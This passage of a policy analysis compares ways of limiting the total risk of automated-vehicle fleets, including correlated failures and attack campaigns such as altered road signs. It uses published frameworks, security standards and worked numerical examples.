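Fraunhofer begins with a target of 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour, which looks tiny to any one driver. In the preview, it considers a driver-assistance system used for more than 1,000 hours in each of more than 100,000 private cars, and concludes that the chance of at least one accident is far from zero. If exactly 100,000 cars each use the system for 1,000 hours, the fleet drives 10⁸ hours, so the expected number of accidents is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent. With a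 million cars, the chance is 63 per cent.

The preview does not give a number for "not expected", so the last column of the table uses an assumed 1 per cent chance over the fleet's life. The last row uses an assumed five years of robotaxi driving at 2,000 hours a year.

| Fleet | Total hours | Chance of at least one event at 10⁻⁹ per hour | Rate per hour needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
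| 100,000 cars, 1,000 hours each | 10⁸ | 9.5% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000,000 cars, 1,000 hours each | 10⁹ | 63% | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 100,000 robotaxis, 10,000 hours each | 10⁹ | 63% | 10⁻¹¹ |

ENFLI counts violations of safety goals rather than deaths. The term "safety goal" comes from ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. "Avoid unintended full braking" could be such a goal. Each goal gets a rating from ASIL A to ASIL D based on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well people could control it. In the simplest version of ENFLI, a violation of an ASIL D goal counts as 1, and each step down divides the weight by ten. If a fleet expects 0.01 violations at level D, 0.3 at C and 2 at B over its life, the weighted total is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.06.

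Fraunhofer notes that ASIL ratings often reflect the worst case rather than the average, and that two goals with the same rating can differ greatly in how often a violation injures someone. Engineers may therefore justify their own weights. If experts cannot agree on reasonable weights, the method might not be usable.

Whether ENFLI is too strict depends on what an automated driver should be compared with. At 25 miles per hour, 10⁸ hours is 2.5 billion miles, over which human drivers would cause about 27 deaths at the 2025 American rate. An automated fleet that caused three would save 24 lives and still fail ENFLI. Fraunhofer instead compares new systems with mature safety-critical systems in cars. It argues that these cause far fewer incidents in the field than the usual fatality targets would allow, so a new system that merely met such a target would be a step backwards. That argument is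 convincing for a driver-assistance feature, which adds its own errors to the driver's, but much weaker for a robotaxi, which replaces the driver and so removes the driver's errors.

The preview does not mention attacks. Its method could in principle include them, because it covers violations that occur when an outside condition, such as an altered sign, triggers a weakness in the system. But the ASIL weights would then tend to understate the risk, because rare situations tend to receive a lower rating and an attacker can create a rare situation on purpose. If stationary lorries seldom block a fast road, failing to detect one could count for a tenth or a hundredth of its true importance in an attack.

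ENFLI caps the chance of any event, regardless of the event's size. A system that expects 0.1 deaths over its life in separate accidents has a 9.5 per cent chance of causing at least one. If the same expected deaths came in groups of 100, the chance would be only 0.1 per cent, and the system would pass a 1 per cent test. A strict enough cap still restricts campaigns, because a campaign counts as an event. Fleet B has a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one campaign over ten years, so it would fail the 1 per cent test even if its cars never had an ordinary crash.

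### A frequency limit for each class of harm

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a separate limit for each class of consequence instead of a single number. Its example has three classes for injuries, ranging from light injuries to deaths, and three for unwanted events without injury, such as frightening a pedestrian or forcing another driver to brake hard. The paper leaves society and industry to set the limits.

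Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types so that every incident belongs to exactly one. Each type contributes to one or more classes, and the combined contributions to a class must stay within its limit. In the illustration, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h causes light injuries 70 per cent of the time and moderate injuries the other 30 per cent. If the limit on moderate injuries were 10⁻⁶ per hour and this type could use half of it, such collisions could happen at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. That maximum rate becomes the safety goal, whatever technology the company uses to meet it.

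The same budget covers software faults, hardware faults and sensor limitations, which existing standards treat separately, so a company cannot meet it by counting only the causes that one standard covers. The authors also warn that if children turn out to be harder to detect than adults, a fleet could meet a low overall limit even though most of the people it kills are children.

The norm limits how often each consequence occurs on average, so clustering does not affect it. A campaign that kills 100 people counts as 100 fatal incidents, averaged into the long-run rate. Warg and colleagues assume for now that an incident with more than two parties can be treated as a sum of two-party incidents. This counts the injuries correctly but does not record that they happened together. They also suggest dividing a strict requirement among redundant sensors, each with a much looser one, which works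 only if the sensors rarely fail for the same reason.

The framework could include correlated failure, because a company may define as many classes as it wants. It could add a class for events that kill ten or more people from a single cause, with a much lower frequency limit. This would put one point of an F-N curve inside the norm.

### Limits that tighten as automated cars spread

The acceptable rate can also depend on how common automated vehicles are. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) derives separate limits for users, passers-by and society as a whole, based on German motorways.

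Users choose the technology and benefit from it, so they may accept more risk from it than passers-by would. Their limit stays at 2.15 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre however many automated cars there are. It equals the existing motorway risk plus a small allowance for new technology. Passers-by did not choose the risk, and Junietz and colleagues set their limit at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per person per year. A person who travels 4,000 kilometres a year on motorways meets more automated cars as their share of traffic grows. If that share is µ, the limit for each automated car is:

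deaths per kilometre ≤ 6.25 × 10⁻¹¹ ÷ µ

Society cares about the total death toll, so the third limit at first lets automated cars raise the overall death rate by at most one standard deviation of its recent yearly variation. The limit then tightens until automated cars have to be three standard deviations better than conventional ones. The table gives all the limits in deaths per 100 million miles, assuming that conventional driving stays at its 2016 level of about 0.25.

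| Automated share of traffic | Users | Passers-by | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Above a share of about 3 per cent, or 1.6 million vehicles in Germany, the limit for passers-by is the strictest. The permitted rate then falls in proportion as the share rises, so the permitted total stays at about 15 deaths a year on German motorways. The limit is a per-kilometre rate, but it caps the risk of the whole fleet, which answers the objection that a fixed rate permits more deaths as the fleet grows.

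The limit may be too strict, because Junietz and colleagues deliberately ignore the benefit that safer cars bring to passers-by. At a share of 50 per cent, the limit would require automated cars to be about 12 times safer than human drivers. They doubt that passers-by would credit the technology with a benefit unless accident statistics showed it conclusively. That is a claim about public opinion, and a regulator could reasonably decide to count the benefit anyway.

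They name cyberattacks and systematic software failures among the new risks that passers-by would resent. But their limits apply to expected rates, so a rare attack campaign counts only as its average toll over time. The limit for society comes closer to covering correlation, because it derives from the normal variation in the yearly toll, about 23 fatal accidents. A campaign that killed 100 people in separate crashes would be more than four times that. A regulator that compared actual yearly counts with this margin would notice such a campaign, but only afterwards. The formula also uses the combined share of all automated cars, so a regulator that wanted to limit the harm from one shared weakness would have to use the share of each perception stack instead.

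Junietz and colleagues do not expect companies to prove any of these rates before launch. They note that each new generation of airliners had a higher fatal accident rate than its predecessors when it entered service, but the lowest rate five to ten years later. They therefore suggest limiting how many vehicles a company may sell at first and publishing the results. The sales limit reduces the harm from faults the company has not yet found.

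### Criteria besides the net rate

Koopman and Widen object to relying on any single measure of total risk. They accept that automated cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, but they want this to be only one of several criteria. The others include following the industry's safety standards, not driving negligently, and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians.

Suppose human drivers would kill eight occupants and four pedestrians over a certain distance, and an automated fleet would kill three occupants and seven pedestrians over the same distance. The total falls from 12 to 10, but pedestrians, who gain least from the service, are worse off. A cap on total deaths would allow this, but a criterion on risk transfer would not.

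None of these criteria measures correlation, but the one on negligent driving can expose a shared fault before it kills anyone. Waymo's cars were cited 12 times for passing school buses, with no known collisions, so these incidents would hardly change an injury rate over millions of miles. A regulator who looks for repeated dangerous behaviour would act on them, as NHTSA did. However, such criteria set no numerical threshold, so a company and a regulator can disagree about how many repetitions amount to negligence. They also apply only after the dangerous behaviour has happened, so they cannot cover an attack that nobody has tried.

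### Caps on the number of vehicles

A regulator can limit the harm from a shared flaw by limiting how many vehicles have it, without estimating any risk. American law does this indirectly. NHTSA may exempt vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards, such as those with no steering wheel, but the statute has long capped a manufacturer's exemptions of this kind at 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period. Bills in Congress have proposed raising the cap to 90,000 or more.

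The cap limits how many people a campaign can kill. Fleet B drives 1.2 billion miles a year, and a campaign against it kills 100 people. If each exempt vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year on the same mix of roads, 2,500 of them would cover 125 million miles, and the same campaign would kill about 10 people. With 90,000 vehicles it would kill about 375. These figures assume that a campaign happens, so they don't depend on how likely one is. For the same reason, the cap limits the loss from correlated failures of any origin, including a faulty update.

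The cap has large gaps as a limit on fleet size. It counts new exemptions per year, so a manufacturer that used it fully for five years could have 12,500 exempt vehicles on the road. It does not apply to robotaxis built from ordinary cars that meet the standards, which is how Waymo could reach 3,871 cars. Two manufacturers using the same perception stack would also each get a full allowance. The EU's limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type has the advantage of applying to the design, but it is also annual.

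A vehicle cap also restricts a very safe fleet as much as a dangerous one. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road increases expected deaths. A cap makes most sense early on, when nobody knows how safe the cars are. Regulators can also impose one after problems appear. In August 2023, after several incidents in San Francisco, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

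### Rules in force in 2026

Neither the new UN regulation nor any rule in force in the EU, the UK or the US in 2026 appears to set a numerical limit on the risk of a whole fleet. The EU's indicative value is an hourly rate, and the UN regulation uses a competent human driver as the standard for each vehicle's driving. In the US, NHTSA can demand a recall for a defect in any number of vehicles, but it has no target for how safe an automated fleet must be.

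British law comes closest to limiting a fleet's total risk. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim concerns total harm, which depends on the size of the fleet and any extra traffic it creates. But it sets no numerical limit, and it compares expected safety with and without the vehicles, so a small chance of a very bad year would matter only through its effect on the average. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

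Regulators could enforce a fleet limit mostly with existing records. EU type approvals, EU crash records and American recall reports already show which vehicles share a design or a software release, so a regulator could use them to count the vehicles that share a perception stack. For a component that one supplier sells to several car makers, the regulator would also need the supplier's sales records.

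## Whether a fleet limit can cover deliberate attacks

Most fleet limits, including those based on expected deaths, ENFLI or F-N curves, depend on how often an event will happen. Past records give at least a rough estimate for a short circuit or a badly towed pickup. But the frequency of attack campaigns depends on people who can study the defences, wait, or change their target. Fleet B's 1 per cent yearly chance of a campaign was invented, and no amount of driving would produce a better figure.

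### Attackers who react to the estimate

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as nuclear reactors. It combines the estimated chance of each failure with its consequences. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security applied it to terrorism. The version in dispute multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and the harm if it does, much as the Fleet B example multiplies the chance of a campaign by its toll.

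Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that probabilistic risk assessment is unsound when the hazard is an intelligent attacker. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker then picks the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, with no idea what will work, might copy the experts' first choice, in which case even a random ranking would prove correct.

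Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender's budget can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the two attacks, or to 200,000 for both. Under a conventional analysis, the defender expects attack B and spends the whole budget on it. The table gives the expected deaths based on their figures.

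| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend the choice whose worst case is least bad, which here is defending against both. The defender can apply this rule with a range of possible attacker behaviour, without a single probability for each attack.

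Success rates from past attacks can also mislead a defender about which weakness to fix. In another of their examples, attacks of type A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and type B only 11 per cent, because skilled attackers mostly chose A and unskilled ones mostly chose B. Within each group, B worked about twice as often as A. Strengthening the defences against A would therefore push both groups towards the attack that works better. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake by protecting its cars against altered signs if attackers then switched to more effective patches on lorries.

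A 2010 paper by Barry Ezell and colleagues called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. Brown and Cox criticized the paper, and Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the alternative would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answer that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

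They also discuss a US military programme for forecasting political crises, which Ezell had cited for its accuracy standards. According to an evaluation they quote, a naive model that mostly repeated recent history came close to those standards but missed every new outbreak of conflict. A yearly forecast of "no campaign against robotaxis this year" could likewise have an excellent record and still miss the first campaign.

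The counterexamples show that a ranking can fail badly, but not that it usually does. Someone who copies a sticker from a video has probably never seen the company's risk assessment and will choose whatever is cheap and easy, so a rough ranking by effort is a reasonable guide to what they will do. It is much less reliable for a patient attacker who can test several methods. A limit on expected deaths also requires a yearly frequency of attacks, which a ranking does not provide.

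### Scoring eight kinds of attack

Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to estimate which perception attacks people would really use. They surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 and sorted the attacks into eight categories. They define risk as the likelihood that someone will use the attack in real life, so their score leaves out the harm it would cause.

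The researchers identified seven factors that affect this likelihood, including how well the attack works and how much the attacker needs to know about the system. The first version of the score uses only three: ease of deployment, stealth and cost. They gave each factor a value of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with higher values for conditions that favor the attacker, and multiplied the three. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with 1/2 as the middle value instead of 2/3.

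| Attack | Ease | Stealth | Cheapness | Score | Score if the middle value is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed picture of an object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Projected light, laser or sound (each) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

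Changing the middle value swaps third and fourth place but leaves the top two the same. Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that their values are subjective and that real ones would require a user study. The ranking matches common sense at the extremes. One laser attack they describe needs about $10,000 of equipment that is hard to carry and visible to everyone in the street, while a printed picture can pass for an advertisement.

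The scores cannot serve as probabilities. A printed picture scores 1, which would mean that someone is certain to use it. Multiplying the factors is also a modelling choice that does not follow from their independence. The scores leave out effectiveness too, so an attack that fails on every production car would score as high as one that always works. For example, a printed pedestrian gets the same score for a car that relies on cameras alone, which it may fool, and for a car whose lidar detects a flat sheet, which is good evidence that the pedestrian is not real.

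Even with those gaps, the ranking could help a company decide which attacks to stage first on a test track, but a regulator could not use it to determine whether Fleet B's yearly chance of a campaign is 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent.

### Scale in vehicle security methods

Vehicle security engineers have long had to rate attacks without knowing how often they will happen. EVITA, a European research project on in-car networks that ran from 2008 to 2011, did so by leaving out the attacker's decision whether to attack. In *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*, Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues assume that someone will carry out any attack that is possible and offers even a small benefit, then rate how hard it is to succeed. They accept that exact figures can't be obtained but argue that relative ratings still allow a ranking.

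EVITA adds up points for the time an attack takes, the expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it requires, and the attacker's access to the target. The total is converted to an attack probability from 1 to 5, with fewer points giving a higher probability. Suppose an expert with specialised equipment needs three months to design an altered sign. That scores 10 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, and the total of 20 gives a probability of 2. Once the design is public, a layman could copy it in a week, which scores 1 point and gives a probability of 5. Publishing the design can therefore raise the rating from 2 to 5 in a day without any change to the car.

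EVITA also included scale in its severity classes, which run from 0 to 4. For safety, they are:

| Class | Harm to people |
|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries |
| 2 | Severe injuries, or light to moderate injuries in several vehicles |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries, or severe injuries in several vehicles |
| 4 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries in several vehicles |

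EVITA's severity scale ranks an attack that can kill in several vehicles above one that can kill in a single vehicle. But class 4 is the highest, so it includes both an attack that can kill in two cars and one that can kill in a hundred thousand. EVITA was concerned with break-ins to a car's electronics. The published part of its attack tree for unwanted braking gives corrupted sensors the lowest probability, because the method it considers is planting malicious code in their firmware, which an attack using an altered sign doesn't require.

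ISO/SAE 21434, the standard that car makers now use, has no higher severity rating for attacks that affect several vehicles. It rates harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe, from the viewpoint of the affected road users. One death is enough for the top safety rating, so a campaign that kills a hundred people cannot rate higher. In *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats in connected vehicles*, Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues criticise the standard for focusing on the individual vehicle and propose simulating the surrounding traffic and counting the casualties at each level of severity. In one of their scenarios, an attacker makes a car brake suddenly and causes a pile-up.

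The impact rating affects how thoroughly engineers work. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2026) explains that, in the standard's optional scheme of assurance levels, the level depends on the impact rating and the attack vector. Neither input includes the number of vehicles, so a component could get the same level in a fleet of ten as in a fleet of a million.

Fowler and Maple (2022), in *Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments*, suggest adding the number of vehicles an attack could affect to risk assessments. They examined 27 incidents and demonstrations from 1996 to 2021. One was a perception attack in which projected images made cars react, and they judged that it could affect vehicles from several manufacturers. Using British registrations, they propose rating an attack severe if it could affect a million vehicles or more, major from 300,000, moderate from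 25,000 and negligible below that.

Under these thresholds, an attack on Waymo's 3,871 cars would have a negligible population rating. That seems wrong for robotaxis, which are concentrated in a few cities and may pass the same junction hundreds of times a day. For altered signs, the number of passes per day would be a better measure. Fowler and Maple also count cars by model, although they combine the counts when an attack affects several models. For perception attacks, cars should be counted by software version or by the supplier's camera.

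UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle approval, requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. It lists example threats and mitigations but does not prescribe how to rate them, and manufacturers mainly use ISO/SAE 21434 to show compliance. Automotive IQ's *Annex 5 Was Written for a Car. Your Fleet Isn't One* points out that the same list of 69 attack vectors applies to a saloon car, a 40-tonne lorry and a city bus with 80 people on board. The regulation also requires manufacturers to mitigate threats within a "reasonable timeframe" but does not specify a number of days.

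UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, suggests hundreds of possible faults and hazards, along with ways to evaluate and reduce the risks (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024, *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety*). Its aim is to show an absence of unreasonable risk rather than to meet a fixed number. Companies usually do this with a safety case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. D'Agostino and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to update their safety cases at certain fleet sizes. A safety case could include a claim about the worst credible attack campaign, and that claim would need revising whenever the fleet grew.

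### A ceiling on the toll of one campaign

A regulator could limit the loss an attack campaign would cause instead of estimating how likely a campaign is. Brown and Cox make a similar recommendation for power grids and other infrastructure. They want the government to put less effort into guessing where attackers will strike and more into building systems that keep working or recover quickly. They cite US military studies that test infrastructure against the worst attacks an adversary could carry out.

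In the invented campaign against Fleet B, altered signs cause 10 deaths a day. If the ceiling is 20 deaths, the company has to detect the campaign and stop the misperceptions within two days. The table changes one factor in the loss formula at a time to show what else would help.

| Measure | Deaths a day | Days until 20 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 |
| Slower driving halves the chance that a misperception kills | 5 | 4 |
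| Only a quarter of the cars run the vulnerable version | 2.5 | 8 |
| A stored map corrects 90 per cent of the misperceptions | 1 | 20 |

The map looks like the best measure by far. A car that obeys the stricter of the map and the camera would stop at a hidden stop sign and ignore a false 85 mph limit. A false stop sign would still make it stop, which is disruptive and could cause a rear-end collision, but is usually less dangerous than running a real one. However, the map cannot help with things it doesn't show, such as a sign put up yesterday or a parked lorry. An attacker who knew about the map would look for these gaps, so the regulator should calculate the toll for the most harmful attack still possible after each measure.

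Slower driving helps with nearly every kind of misperception. Going from 35 to 25 mph roughly halves the energy in a collision and gives the car more time to brake. But a permanent speed limit makes every trip slower, including in the many years when nobody attacks. A company could instead slow its cars only near places where the cars' reports look odd.

The map can also speed up the response. In the example, 200 cars pass each altered sign every day and half of them misread it, so each sign produces a conflict with the map about every 14 minutes. If ten conflicts at one sign trigger an alarm, the alarm comes after about two and a half hours, by which time the campaign has caused one death on average. Parked vans and overgrown hedges would cause false alarms, so the company would need staff to check each alarm quickly. It would then have to route its cars around the affected places or suspend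 service, because software repairs have taken weeks.

A limit on the average death toll still leaves a large chance that a single campaign will exceed it. If a campaign causes 20 deaths on average before the company stops it, and the deaths are otherwise independent, there is a 44 per cent chance of more than 20. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the average has to be about 14, which means stopping the campaign within 34 hours.

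The ceiling can also set the size of the fleet. Fleet B's campaign causes one death a day for every 10,000 cars, so if the density of cars on the streets grows with the fleet:

cars allowed on one version = ceiling ÷ (deaths per car per day × days to stop a campaign)

| Days to stop a campaign | Cars allowed under a ceiling of 20 deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 9 | 22,000 |
| 44 | 4,500 |

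The rows for one, nine and 44 days match the times Waymo took to first respond to the flood, the construction-zone errors and the school-bus errors. Those faults killed nobody, and a company would probably notice a deadly campaign sooner. Waymo's 3,871 cars would fit under the limit even in the last row. But a company that wanted 100,000 cars on one version would first have to prove, perhaps in unannounced drills, that it could stop a campaign in two days. This rule is fairer than a fixed cap on vehicles because a company that proves it can respond faster can run a larger fleet.

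A proven fast response might also deter some attackers. Brown and Cox note that a defender can reduce a threat by credibly showing that an attack would achieve little, which is not possible with earthquakes or worn parts.

### Objections to a ceiling

An attacker could alter more signs. With 300 instead of 100, the attack in the example would cause 30 deaths a day and reach the ceiling in 16 hours. But more sites also produce more evidence. Suppose the company recognises the pattern after four deaths and needs another six hours to withdraw its cars. The toll would then be 6.5 deaths with 100 signs and 11.5 with 300, and it would reach the ceiling of 20 with 640. Altering that many would take a group of people or a lot of time, and anyone caught at one sign could expose the rest.

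This reply still depends on a judgement about attackers. A regulator who sets the ceiling for a campaign of up to 640 signs has decided that larger campaigns are too unlikely to plan for. That judgement is much easier than estimating the yearly probability of an attack, because it concerns what attackers can do rather than what they will choose to do. It could still be wrong, particularly if attackers find a method that doesn't require visiting each site, such as a malicious software update, which would need a separate limit.

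Tampered signs also harm human drivers, so the ceiling for automated vehicles should count only the deaths beyond those that human drivers would have caused under the same tampering. If someone removes a stop sign from a junction with 10,000 vehicles a day and one human driver in ten fails to stop, 980 human drivers a day will run the junction, compared with 100 of the fleet's cars in the example. A car with a stored map might do better than either. This rule would exclude most of the deaths from a missing sign but still count those from a sign that people can read and the software cannot. Tampering that only the software misreads also tends to last longer, because residents will report a missing sign but may not notice a few stickers.

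A stronger objection is that delaying deployment can lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), compared allowing automated vehicles on the road once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In the long run, waiting saved no lives in any of the futures they modelled, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

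The same reasoning applies to a ceiling that keeps cars off the road. Suppose a company wants to expand from 100,000 cars to a million in the same cities, and its cars have half the death rate of human drivers. The extra 900,000 cars would save about 59 lives a year at the 2025 American rate, but they would also raise the deaths from a two-day attack campaign from 20 to 200. Blocking the expansion would reduce expected deaths only if the yearly chance of a campaign is above about 33 per cent. If the cars are only 10 per cent safer than human drivers, that threshold falls to about 7 per cent.

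A regulator should limit the size of a fleet with a proven safety record only as a last resort. Faster detection, a map check and running several software versions on the same streets all reduce the loss from an attack without keeping safer cars off the road, although extra versions have drawbacks. The case for a size limit is much stronger for a new, unproven fleet.

Kalra and Groves compared total deaths, so they gave no extra weight to deaths that happen together, as a ceiling does. Whoever sets the ceiling at 20 has decided that 21 deaths from one set of altered signs are unacceptable, while a larger number of unrelated deaths may be tolerable. No calculation can show that 20 is right and 50 is wrong. In the expansion example, with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a campaign, a ceiling enforced by fleet size alone would forgo saving about 59 lives a year to avoid an average of about two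 deaths a year. A per-mile target also depends on a judgement, which is that it makes no difference how deaths are grouped. An elected government, or a regulator answerable to one, should make the choice in public with figures like these beside it, and not leave it to a company's security engineers.
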